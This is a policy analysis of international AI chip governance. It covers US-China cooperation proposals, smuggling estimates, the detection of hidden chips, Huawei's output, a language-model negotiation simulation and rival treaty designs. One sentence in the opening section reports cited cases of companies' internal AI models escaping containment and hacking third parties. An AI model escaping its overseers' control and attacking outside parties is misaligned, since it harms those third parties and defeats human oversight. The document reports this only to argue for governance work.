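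In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, a November article in Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Aarne and Petrie's model showed that this depends on how much a government values winning. The second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, addresses enforcement and argues that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

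AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes an international body with inspectors in laboratories and data centres, who could question staff and examine the hardware. Governments could then decide which limits the inspectors should enforce. Inspections don't require new chips, so they could start sooner than a plan that depends on limits built into chips. But both governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most valuable companies.

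The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a smaller first step. It urged the United States and China to use their meeting planned for September 2026 to gain time for work on controlling AI, and pointed to recent cases in which companies' internal models had escaped containment and hacked third parties.

In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment recommended that the United States and China share research on safety tests and safeguards. The United States may lead for now, but Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power, and the next advance could come from them. China also has four years of experience with detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models, which in Carnegie's view didn't dramatically slow innovation. An agreement to share research would be much easier to reach because neither side would have to supply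 chips or admit inspectors, but it wouldn't oblige either side to stop training a model that failed a shared test.

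## Measurements and simulations of whether chip controls could hold

A state that refuses the rules of a chip regime could still smuggle chips, keep old ones that inspectors never find, or make its own. Most of the proposals treat these sources as small or manageable. By late 2026 researchers had enough data to check this, though their smuggling estimates are still rough.

### How many chips reached China

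Early writers thought smuggling was a minor problem. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report by the think tank IAPS, found that it was limited but might grow. Belfield still called it small in 2024.

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist, who had designed the CNAS chip registry, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

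They got this number from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different plausible inputs and records the spread of results. The model includes two routes into China. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy large batches from server makers. Some inputs, such as the size of orders, came from news reports, and the rest were judgements. As a rough check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a claimed total stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

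Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3% of the world's. The yearly figure tripled from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the US restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

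Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, using evidence from the export side and from the Chinese side. For the export estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled up the rest by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. For the Chinese estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers by their likely sales and added chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

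The two results agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling if 10% of it is detected as it does if 80% is. The Chinese side of Epoch AI's estimate also borrows much of its method from Grunewald and Fist's CNAS study, so the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates aren't independent.

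Half of the alleged total comes from one American prosecution. The Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Super Micro and arrested an executive. It accuses them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending the servers on to China. Epoch AI puts this at about 80,000 chips, many of them Nvidia's newer B200s, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. The indictment says that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and elsewhere that most of the servers did, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them arrived. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in its database.

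A later comparison of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

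Smuggling was sizable even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but governments had hardly tried to stop it. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made more than twice as much profit from three reported cases as the Bureau of Industry and Security spends on export enforcement in a year. Smuggling on this scale should be easy to detect. If a million controlled chips were abroad and smugglers had taken 140,000 of them, the formula behind the CNAS registry implies that 16 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

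### Finding the chips that already exist

A registry can track new chips from the factory, but millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and sort their measures into three tasks for inspectors: monitoring known chips, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

The first two tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is computing, they can cut its power. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production, since only a handful of plants make the chips and their memory. There is no such fallback for undeclared chips, because inspectors would have to find the data centre before they could shut it down.

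Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

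Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, about three million chips. Inspectors could find more than this, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Under a treaty, owners would also have to declare their chips, and most of them probably would.

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Satellite images reliably show those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s.

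The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public data with only four sites below 10 megawatts, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit applies to owners who aren't trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret. However, if a treaty tracks new chips properly, inspectors have to search for old ones only once, when the treaty begins.

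### What the missing chips could compute

At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for smaller runs and other numbers of chips. The 140,000 chips in the 2024 estimate included many older A100s, so they are together equivalent to about 103,000 H100s.

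| H100 equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (one reported smuggling order) | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 (about the smallest site that satellites reliably show) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 103,000 (median estimate of smuggling in 2024) | 7 hours | 2.8 days | 28 days |
| 660,000 (median estimate of smuggling through 2025) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 4.4 days |

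The last two rows overstate the danger, because smuggled chips go to many buyers who cannot connect them into one cluster. The first row is more realistic and represents a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s that a broker reportedly handled for a Chinese customer. That customer would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP but could break the 10^24 limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues in under two weeks.

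Suppliers would have an easier task under Belfield's agreement, which only has to keep a state from competing at the frontier. Even a developer with all 660,000 smuggled chips would need about 24 years to complete the 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run that Belfield thought possible by 2030.

Any fixed ceiling becomes weaker as training a given model takes less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s 290 days to train now would take them about 97 days next year and 32 the year after. A developer could instead keep the same schedule and use fewer chips. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and these would fit in a building that satellites may not pick out.

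Regulators could lower the ceiling to keep pace, as the "pause button" paper recommends, but they would then have to find smaller and more numerous sites. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would become more expensive but still work, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### China's own chips

Belfield's view was that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The best test of this is a September 2026 report by Epoch AI, which estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because these chips are much slower than Nvidia's, they amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

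Much of this production still depends on foreign parts. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before new American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply.

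If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply would raise that to only about 11% in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI also doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before the 2030s.

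Belfield's claim of "years" therefore looks right so far, but it's too early to judge "decades". The forecast also suggests that the suppliers will still have something valuable to offer China at the end of the decade, at least if China wants to keep up with the United States.

If China refused to join a treaty, the suppliers could not enforce a training limit of 10^26 or even 10^24 FLOP by withholding chips, even if they ended smuggling completely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. It has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, but at 40% of full speed it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks and 10^24 in less than nine hours. Huawei's weaker software would probably make it slower, though hardly slow enough to matter.

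### Chips years behind, models months behind

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese AI models trail American ones by much less. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the previous month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead over China might have collapsed.

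On a harder test, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

Estimates from later in the year still disagree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks models that anyone can download, a group in which Chinese companies are strong. It put these models four months behind the best closed models overall in May, and six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a record low performance gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*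 that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers.

These figures partly measure different things. A 3% difference in scores can equal many months of progress when scores are already near the maximum, and users' votes on everyday answers are weak evidence of performance on the hardest tasks. A lag of four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate.

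According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, yet Chinese developers stayed within a year of the frontier. That is a modest result for four years of controls. Withholding chips from a country that rejected safety rules might therefore delay a dangerous model there by months, which could be useful if others spent the time on safeguards.

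But Chinese developers got this close largely with foreign chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models with known hardware that were developed solely by Chinese organisations by 2025, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Because the suppliers' controls have been leaky, the present lag probably understates what tight controls would achieve.

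### Simulated bargaining over chips

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate a deal between Washington and Beijing, since measurements of chips can't settle whether the two would ever make one. The benchmark tests how well language models predict who will be affected by a policy and how they will respond. In one case study, on the American chip controls of October 2022, language models play 13 parties to the dispute, including both governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI companies, TSMC, Taiwan, the European Union, India and the allied toolmakers. Each model received a file on its party's past actions, aims and limits, compiled largely from public records.

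In the first exercise, the parties only argued, and almost none changed position over ten rounds. One of 370 stances changed when DeepSeek's model played all the roles, and 13 of 390 changed when Alibaba's Qwen played them. The companies on both sides wanted looser limits, but the simulated Chinese government was content for the controls to stay because they gave it a reason to build its own industry.

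In the second exercise, each party first stated the step it would take alone, then proposed joint projects to specific partners, who could accept, reject or counter. After six rounds they had formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese party. One group planned chip factories and packaging lines that excluded China, while the other planned Chinese investment funds.

Le and colleagues then changed the instructions so that each party had to include a rival, and 37 of 72 coalitions included parties from both the US and Chinese sides. The parties agreed on a class of weaker chips that both sides would verify and trade freely, exemptions for older chip technology, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. They also agreed to exchange compute for safety commitments, which is the basic bargain of a safety regime. Every deal excluded the most advanced chips.

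In the simulation by Le and colleagues, the models cooperated across the two blocs because the researchers told them to. No outside body can give Washington and Beijing such an order, so the result does not show that the two powers can cooperate if pushed. The paper's appendix calls the division between the blocs "a preference rather than an inability", but the main text attributes the contrast to the instruction, which is the safer reading.

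The simulation has other weaknesses as evidence of how states would behave. Both models were trained on text up to about 2024, which probably included accounts of how governments and companies responded to the 2022 controls. The two separate blocs in the simulation may simply reproduce those accounts. The files contain public statements, lawsuits and lobbying, but little about private negotiations, where governments would discuss concessions of this kind. The models also faced no consequences for signing a bad agreement, unlike a president, who could lose an election or a war.

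GPS-Bench's own scores give little reason to trust the interaction between simulated parties. Without extra training, a single model that saw the whole case scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting whether a policy would help or harm each party. Separate models playing the parties scored 0.65, and 0.70 after three rounds of messages. The simulated deals can also take the wrong form. In one case, the models playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other, but the real companies had made separate commitments to the same government programme.

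The exercise is more useful as a source of ideas. For example, a negotiator could ask officials on both sides what would make the verified class of weaker chips unacceptable. Le and colleagues have also stored 68 predictions about measures whose outcome isn't known yet, to be scored after the current US Congress ends in January 2027. A good result would show that the method can forecast legislation, but it would be much weaker evidence about a chip treaty between rivals, because there are no past cases to learn from.

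## The designs compared: order of steps, membership and China

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published six main designs for using control of AI chips to make AI development safer. The row on guaranteed chips is based on *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which proposed shared signing keys. The last row covers the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI.

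| Design | First step | Entry condition | Who judges compliance | Penalty | China's route in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | A new AI organisation, which a small group may start | Pass an audit of national AI oversight | The organisation's auditors | Ban on goods embodying AI; optional chip ban | Pass the audit, with no promise of chips |
| Guaranteed chips | A chip design that rivals trust | Use the chips and follow common norms | The chips' reports, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Retaliation, or chips that refuse the job | Founder with a veto over the rules |
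| Chips for Peace | Joint allied export controls | Accept all three commitments | Inspectors and fellow members | Expulsion and loss of chips | Undecided |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Allied chip registry | Agency finds the state compliant | International AI Agency | No large chip orders until the state complies | Open on paper, but the agency would probably exclude it |
| Pause Button | Voluntary registry and customer checks | Not set | National licensing offices and inspectors | Lost licences, updates and design software; sanctions | Not set |
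| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Joint declaration by American and Chinese leaders | Accept the rules | Technical body under a US–Chinese council | Chip ban, sanctions, finally force | Founder with a veto |

### A supplier: the Netherlands

The Dutch government has leverage over every design because ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but only some of the designs give the government much influence over decisions.

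Belfield names the Netherlands as one of five states whose cooperation would be enough to run the Secure Chips Agreement. He doesn't explain how the five would vote, or what would happen if the Dutch kept selling to a country the agency had rejected. He is clearer about the joint frontier project, in which he expects the United States to consult its partners and then decide. If it shut its allies out, they could start their own project, pooling Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield considers this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection. The Dutch could therefore threaten to join such a project during negotiations, but they probably wouldn't carry out the threat.

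Under the certified-jurisdictions design, the Netherlands would pass or fail on its AI oversight, and being home to ASML wouldn't count in its favor. The EU's AI Act should help it pass. If it failed, members would ban Dutch goods whose supply chains embody AI. Read literally, the ban could include lithography machines, but members would surely exempt them to keep their own chip factories supplied.

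The Pause Button and guaranteed chips would both closely monitor Dutch chipmaking machines but leave any Dutch vote to the European Union. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts extreme ultraviolet machines at the top of its list of equipment to track, but gives the EU as an example of a quota holder. Aarne and Petrie would reserve signing keys for major states or blocs, register chipmaking machines, and use random inspections to check that each machine was still on its declared production line.

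The Dutch would lose most under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, because the United States and China would both have to approve each ASML sale, and the Netherlands would start without a seat on the council that decides.

### An importer: the United Arab Emirates

In 2025 the United States agreed to plans for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and didn't ask for a law on dangerous AI in return. All six designs would therefore make the country meet new conditions to get chips it has already been promised.

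Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state needs frontier AI rules that satisfy the agency in order to get chips. But Belfield describes the test in two ways. In one version suppliers refuse states that the agency hasn't found compliant, and in the other they refuse states that don't take part in the agency. If the agency consists of American allies, a well-regulated UAE would pass the first test but might fail the second.

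Chips for Peace has a similar gap. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, so it is unclear whether the UAE, a monarchy, could join. It is also unclear whether the UAE would give or receive under benefit-sharing. The states that gain most from frontier AI have to pay, and the UAE might be one of them because of its five-gigawatt AI campus.

The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would probably hurt an oil exporter less than a manufacturing country such as South Korea, since crude oil embodies little AI on most readings. The optional chip ban would matter far more to the UAE. The Pause Button's council would sort buyers into classes and limit their orders on safety, geopolitical and developmental grounds. The UAE could therefore run its data centres faultlessly and still receive fewer chips than a country with closer ties to the council's members.

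The remaining two designs depend less on friendly relations. With guaranteed chips, the UAE could buy without being a member, and the hardware would verify how it used them. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, its orders would have a presumption of approval, but the Abu Dhabi campus could do little more than run existing models. That may be tolerable for a state that mainly wants to sell computing power but a poor deal for one that wants its own frontier developer.

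### The rival: China

The proposals would give China anything from a veto to nothing. The guaranteed-chips proposal and the treaty by Scher and colleagues would both make China a founder, but only the treaty would give Chinese companies a presumption of approval for chip purchases. Under the certified-jurisdictions proposal, China would escape the import ban if it passed an audit, but it might still get no chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would let China earn access from an agency that it probably couldn't join. O'Keefe's argument for admitting China depends on China becoming able to do without the allies.

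The Pause Button has no entry rule. This matters most for China, because China also makes chips. The paper's examples of quota holders are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The quota is meant to slow everyone, but if China stayed outside, it would hold back TSMC and Samsung while SMIC kept expanding, and China's share of new chips would rise each year.

### Allies first or China first

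Starting with allies is easier than starting with China. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its partners supply more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain. They already coordinate some export controls, and other states want what they sell. A few governments could agree on rules and then attract other states by offering access to these products, whereas negotiations with China might produce nothing for years.

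Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a stronger version in a late 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share AI's benefits with a widening group of supporters. Eventually the adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Amodei compared part of this to Atoms for Peace. But the bargain requires adversaries to give up competing with the democracies, which is much more than following safety rules. A Chinese official reading the essay could reasonably conclude that passing an audit would never be enough.

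*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, quotes Amodei's plan and rejects it. It traces American policy to AI safety researchers, who argued that governments could prevent misuse by controlling compute, and to Washington strategists, who argued that America should exploit "choke point" technologies. By 2022, it says, a general worry about misuse had become a policy aimed at China. The essay puts the cost to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting China's retaliatory curbs on rare earths and other minerals. It also argues that the official reason for the controls is weak because China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military.

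Its most serious charge is that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can be global without China. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might even move against the island when it otherwise wouldn't.

The word "blocked" is too strong, because China took part in the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a year after the controls began. The Cairo Review credits the summit process with much progress over 18 months, and reports that China presented its own AI safety institute in Paris in February 2025. Chinese officials were evidently willing to discuss testing while American officials withheld chips. The summits produced no agreement about the chips themselves, so the essay's complaint is right on that narrower point. The Taiwan scenario is possible but speculative.

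Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, make a more moderate case for approaching China early. They accept that the controls have slowed China, but think this only delays its getting very powerful AI. They want a deal before Beijing puts its whole industrial base behind the technology, since China could probably build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States. O'Keefe's timing is nearly the reverse, because the case for admitting China becomes strong only after its chip industry has succeeded.

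The United States would begin by assuring China that it doesn't mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. The two countries would then work out how to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking compute. Brundage and Werner suggest as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to check whether their methods worked before relying on them in a treaty.

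Brundage and Werner would let the United States and China go on competing, and they don't offer chips as a reward for safety. Starting with China can therefore mean starting talks while the export controls stay in place. The Cairo Review goes further and suggests building confidence by easing controls on hardware for running finished models. Washington has since allowed sales to China that go beyond this, including the H200, but as a matter of trade. The sales are therefore weak evidence of whether the same concession would have earned anything in safety talks.

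Exclusion has surely given China more reason to build its own chip industry and guaranteed Huawei some customers. But Beijing had spent the decade before the controls investing in chip independence, as Brundage and Werner note, so it already wanted its own factories and would probably still want them after a deal. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still below 4% of Nvidia's. The better argument for starting with China is that safety will otherwise look like a pretext. The United States justified the 2022 rule on military and human rights grounds, and it asked for no safety measures when it relaxed its terms in 2026. Few people in Beijing would believe Washington if it announced next year that the controls had always been about safety.

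Governments can combine the two orders. Belfield says the AI summits ran on two tracks, with a large meeting that included China and a smaller one for American allies. Trager and colleagues recommend something similar. This looks better than either order alone, provided that the allied group publishes conditions China could meet. Without them, diplomats on the track that includes China will have nothing to offer.

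### Why a promise of chips is hard to believe

Even if China adopted every rule the suppliers asked for, it would still have to trust them to approve its orders from then on. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal would leave both sides better off but one of them can't bind itself to keep it. James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to explain why rational governments sometimes go to war.

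An example with invented numbers shows how much a state would need to trust its suppliers. Suppose the state would gain $20 billion a year from imported chips, and compliance would cost it $5 billion. If p is the probability that the suppliers keep their promise, complying is worthwhile when 20p > 5, or p > 25%. Now suppose the imports would also shrink the state's own chip industry, so that a broken promise would cost it another $30 billion. Complying is then worthwhile only when 20p − 30(1 − p) − 5 > 0, or p > 70%.

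The sensible course for such a state is to sign the agreement but keep its factories running. The suppliers might see this as preparation for cheating.

The problem is worse for chips because they age quickly. Belfield counts this as an advantage, since suppliers keep their leverage without having to recover chips they have already sold. But it also means that ten years of good access do not protect a buyer if suppliers refuse to sell in the eleventh.

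China would also consider the American record. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces export controls from chips to model weights and then to whole models. When Washington rescinded the Diffusion rule, the Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it stayed in force, so officials can bring back restrictions without a new law. After the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July, but with tighter guardrails. The foreign customers affected included allies, and China would expect worse treatment than they received.

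Suppliers also have reasons for distrust. Export controls assume that someone can check what a buyer does with the chips after the sale, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do this. China could promise to keep its imported chips out of weapons laboratories, keep that promise, and still be unable to prove it.

### Which designs answer it

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, an agency would judge compliance against agreed safeguards, and a state that lost access could regain it. This improves on leaving the decision to a licence officer's discretion. Belfield also gives the agency a mandate to promote access, but the agreement only forbids sales to states that fail and would not oblige any supplier to sell to a state that passed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least pairs its export rule with a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

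The same weakness is more obvious for certified jurisdictions, because certification was never meant to guarantee them chips. Chips for Peace can't solve the problem for a country whose eligibility is undecided. Under the Pause Button, the council could move a buyer into a lower class, and the paper doesn't limit the council's reasons for doing so.

Under the design by Scher and colleagues, if Washington stopped approving chips, Beijing could use its veto to stop sales of chipmaking equipment without leaving the treaty. A penalty that both sides can impose at once is more convincing than a promise. The drawback is that disputes between the two governments could disrupt the world's chip industry.

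Guaranteed chips are the most direct answer, though only for chips that a state already has. No government could change the rules on them by itself. Aarne and Petrie add two protections that would still hold if the United States changed its mind. The chips could permanently allow approved jobs, such as running a model that all sides had judged safe. A leading state could also place its best models on other states' chips in encrypted form. The recipients could then use the models privately but not copy them, and the leading state couldn't take them back. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a benefit that neither side can abuse.

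But the special hardware in a chip cannot force a supplier to make the next sale. The system also could not stop a country with its own factories from making powerful chips without that hardware, so members would have to keep renegotiating which chips needed it. The hardware is years away.

Aarne and Petrie expect rival states to want different promises. A leading state would prefer to guarantee only that its AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, for example by making their nuclear weapons useless, and to keep the rest of its lead. A lagging state would want a guarantee of the balance of power, such as a cap on everyone's compute or a right to share the best models. It would want this early, because if it accepted the narrower promise and an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, it might by then be too weak to object.

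This favours small trades that start soon. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could begin without a treaty, by proving simple facts about a new model, such as how much compute went into it and which tests it passed. If one side stopped, the other could stop too, and neither would have lost much. A few years of this would give both governments something they lack now, a record to judge each other by.

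### Haves and have-nots

Belfield expects a chip agreement to face the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides haves from have-nots, and cites Kjølv Egeland's 2017 Oxford thesis on nuclear hierarchy. That year, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power joined it. A chip regime that caused similar resentment might keep its members but lose much of its authority.

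The nuclear treaty recognises only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and no other state can ever earn that status through good behaviour. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country that failed to qualify could reform and qualify later, so on paper membership depends on conduct. The proposed joint project would make this distinction less clear by giving its own members priority for new chips.

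The Chemical Weapons Convention, a different precedent, avoids this division by forbidding the same weapons to all 193 members. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the convention as one of its models. A training ceiling that also bound American companies would be fairer in this sense than a rule about who deserves chips, although most chips would stay in the United States. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has such a ceiling but gives two states a veto, so the complaint would shift from unequal access to chips to unequal voting power.

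O'Keefe relies on benefit-sharing to make Chips for Peace legitimate, but concedes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short. France's national AI commission has made more concrete proposals, including a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. At 2025 prices, the whole fund would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s, even if none of it went on buildings or electricity.

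Supporters of certification have another reply to the charge of overreach. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* argues that national and regional rules can't be enough, because AI's harms and its supply chains both cross borders. This is as good a reason to give everyone a say in writing the rules as it is to make the rules cover everyone, but most of the chip designs give small states little or no say.

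### Views from China and from unaligned states

China's government has acknowledged the dangers of AI but rejected the American method of addressing them. Aarne and Petrie cite its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as evidence that governments agree on the need to avoid losing control of AI. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain.

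Beijing objects to foreign governments deciding who gets the hardware, but it doesn't seem to object to measuring compute. A draft of China's AI law ties extra scrutiny to the amount of compute used in training, according to Belfield, much as the EU's AI Act does. Chinese regulators might therefore accept a threshold that they enforced themselves or helped to set.

Chinese scholars have been more willing to work with foreigners than Chinese companies have. In 2025 Chinese AI safety researchers met counterparts from American laboratories and several governments' safety institutes in Singapore, in a process that produced a shared list of research priorities. No leading Chinese AI developer attended. An essay in The Cairo Review describes the Chinese government's position as unclear and reports that American blacklists make it harder for some Chinese AI organisations to attend international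 conferences. Washington could ease that restriction with very little sacrifice and without selling any chips.

Belfield responds to Chinese objections by arguing that his agreement would at least open a path that the present controls keep closed. Aarne and Petrie argue more broadly that governments that believed AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons would control chips in any case, and that a shared design would be more open and protect users' privacy better than American controls do. Both replies compare a proposed regime with the existing restrictions, but Beijing also has in mind a future in which it does not need chips supplied under either, and it may accept several years of weaker chips to get there.

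Writers outside the two blocs have mostly asked for influence. Gomes, writing from Brazil, wants regional bodies to verify chips and any shutdown to require approval from several parties. Cecil Abungu and two colleagues argued in 2023 that countries such as India and Singapore could matter far more to governing catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. Belfield cites their paper in a footnote and leaves the Global South's bargaining power to later research.

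The Pause Button paper would give such countries a role in inspections but no vote on the rules. Regional groups such as ASEAN would coordinate inspections and check local reports, and states that lack regulators would receive foreign funding. These countries could reasonably ask for a larger role, because chips bound for forbidden buyers often pass through their ports and data centres, which no supplier can monitor without their help.
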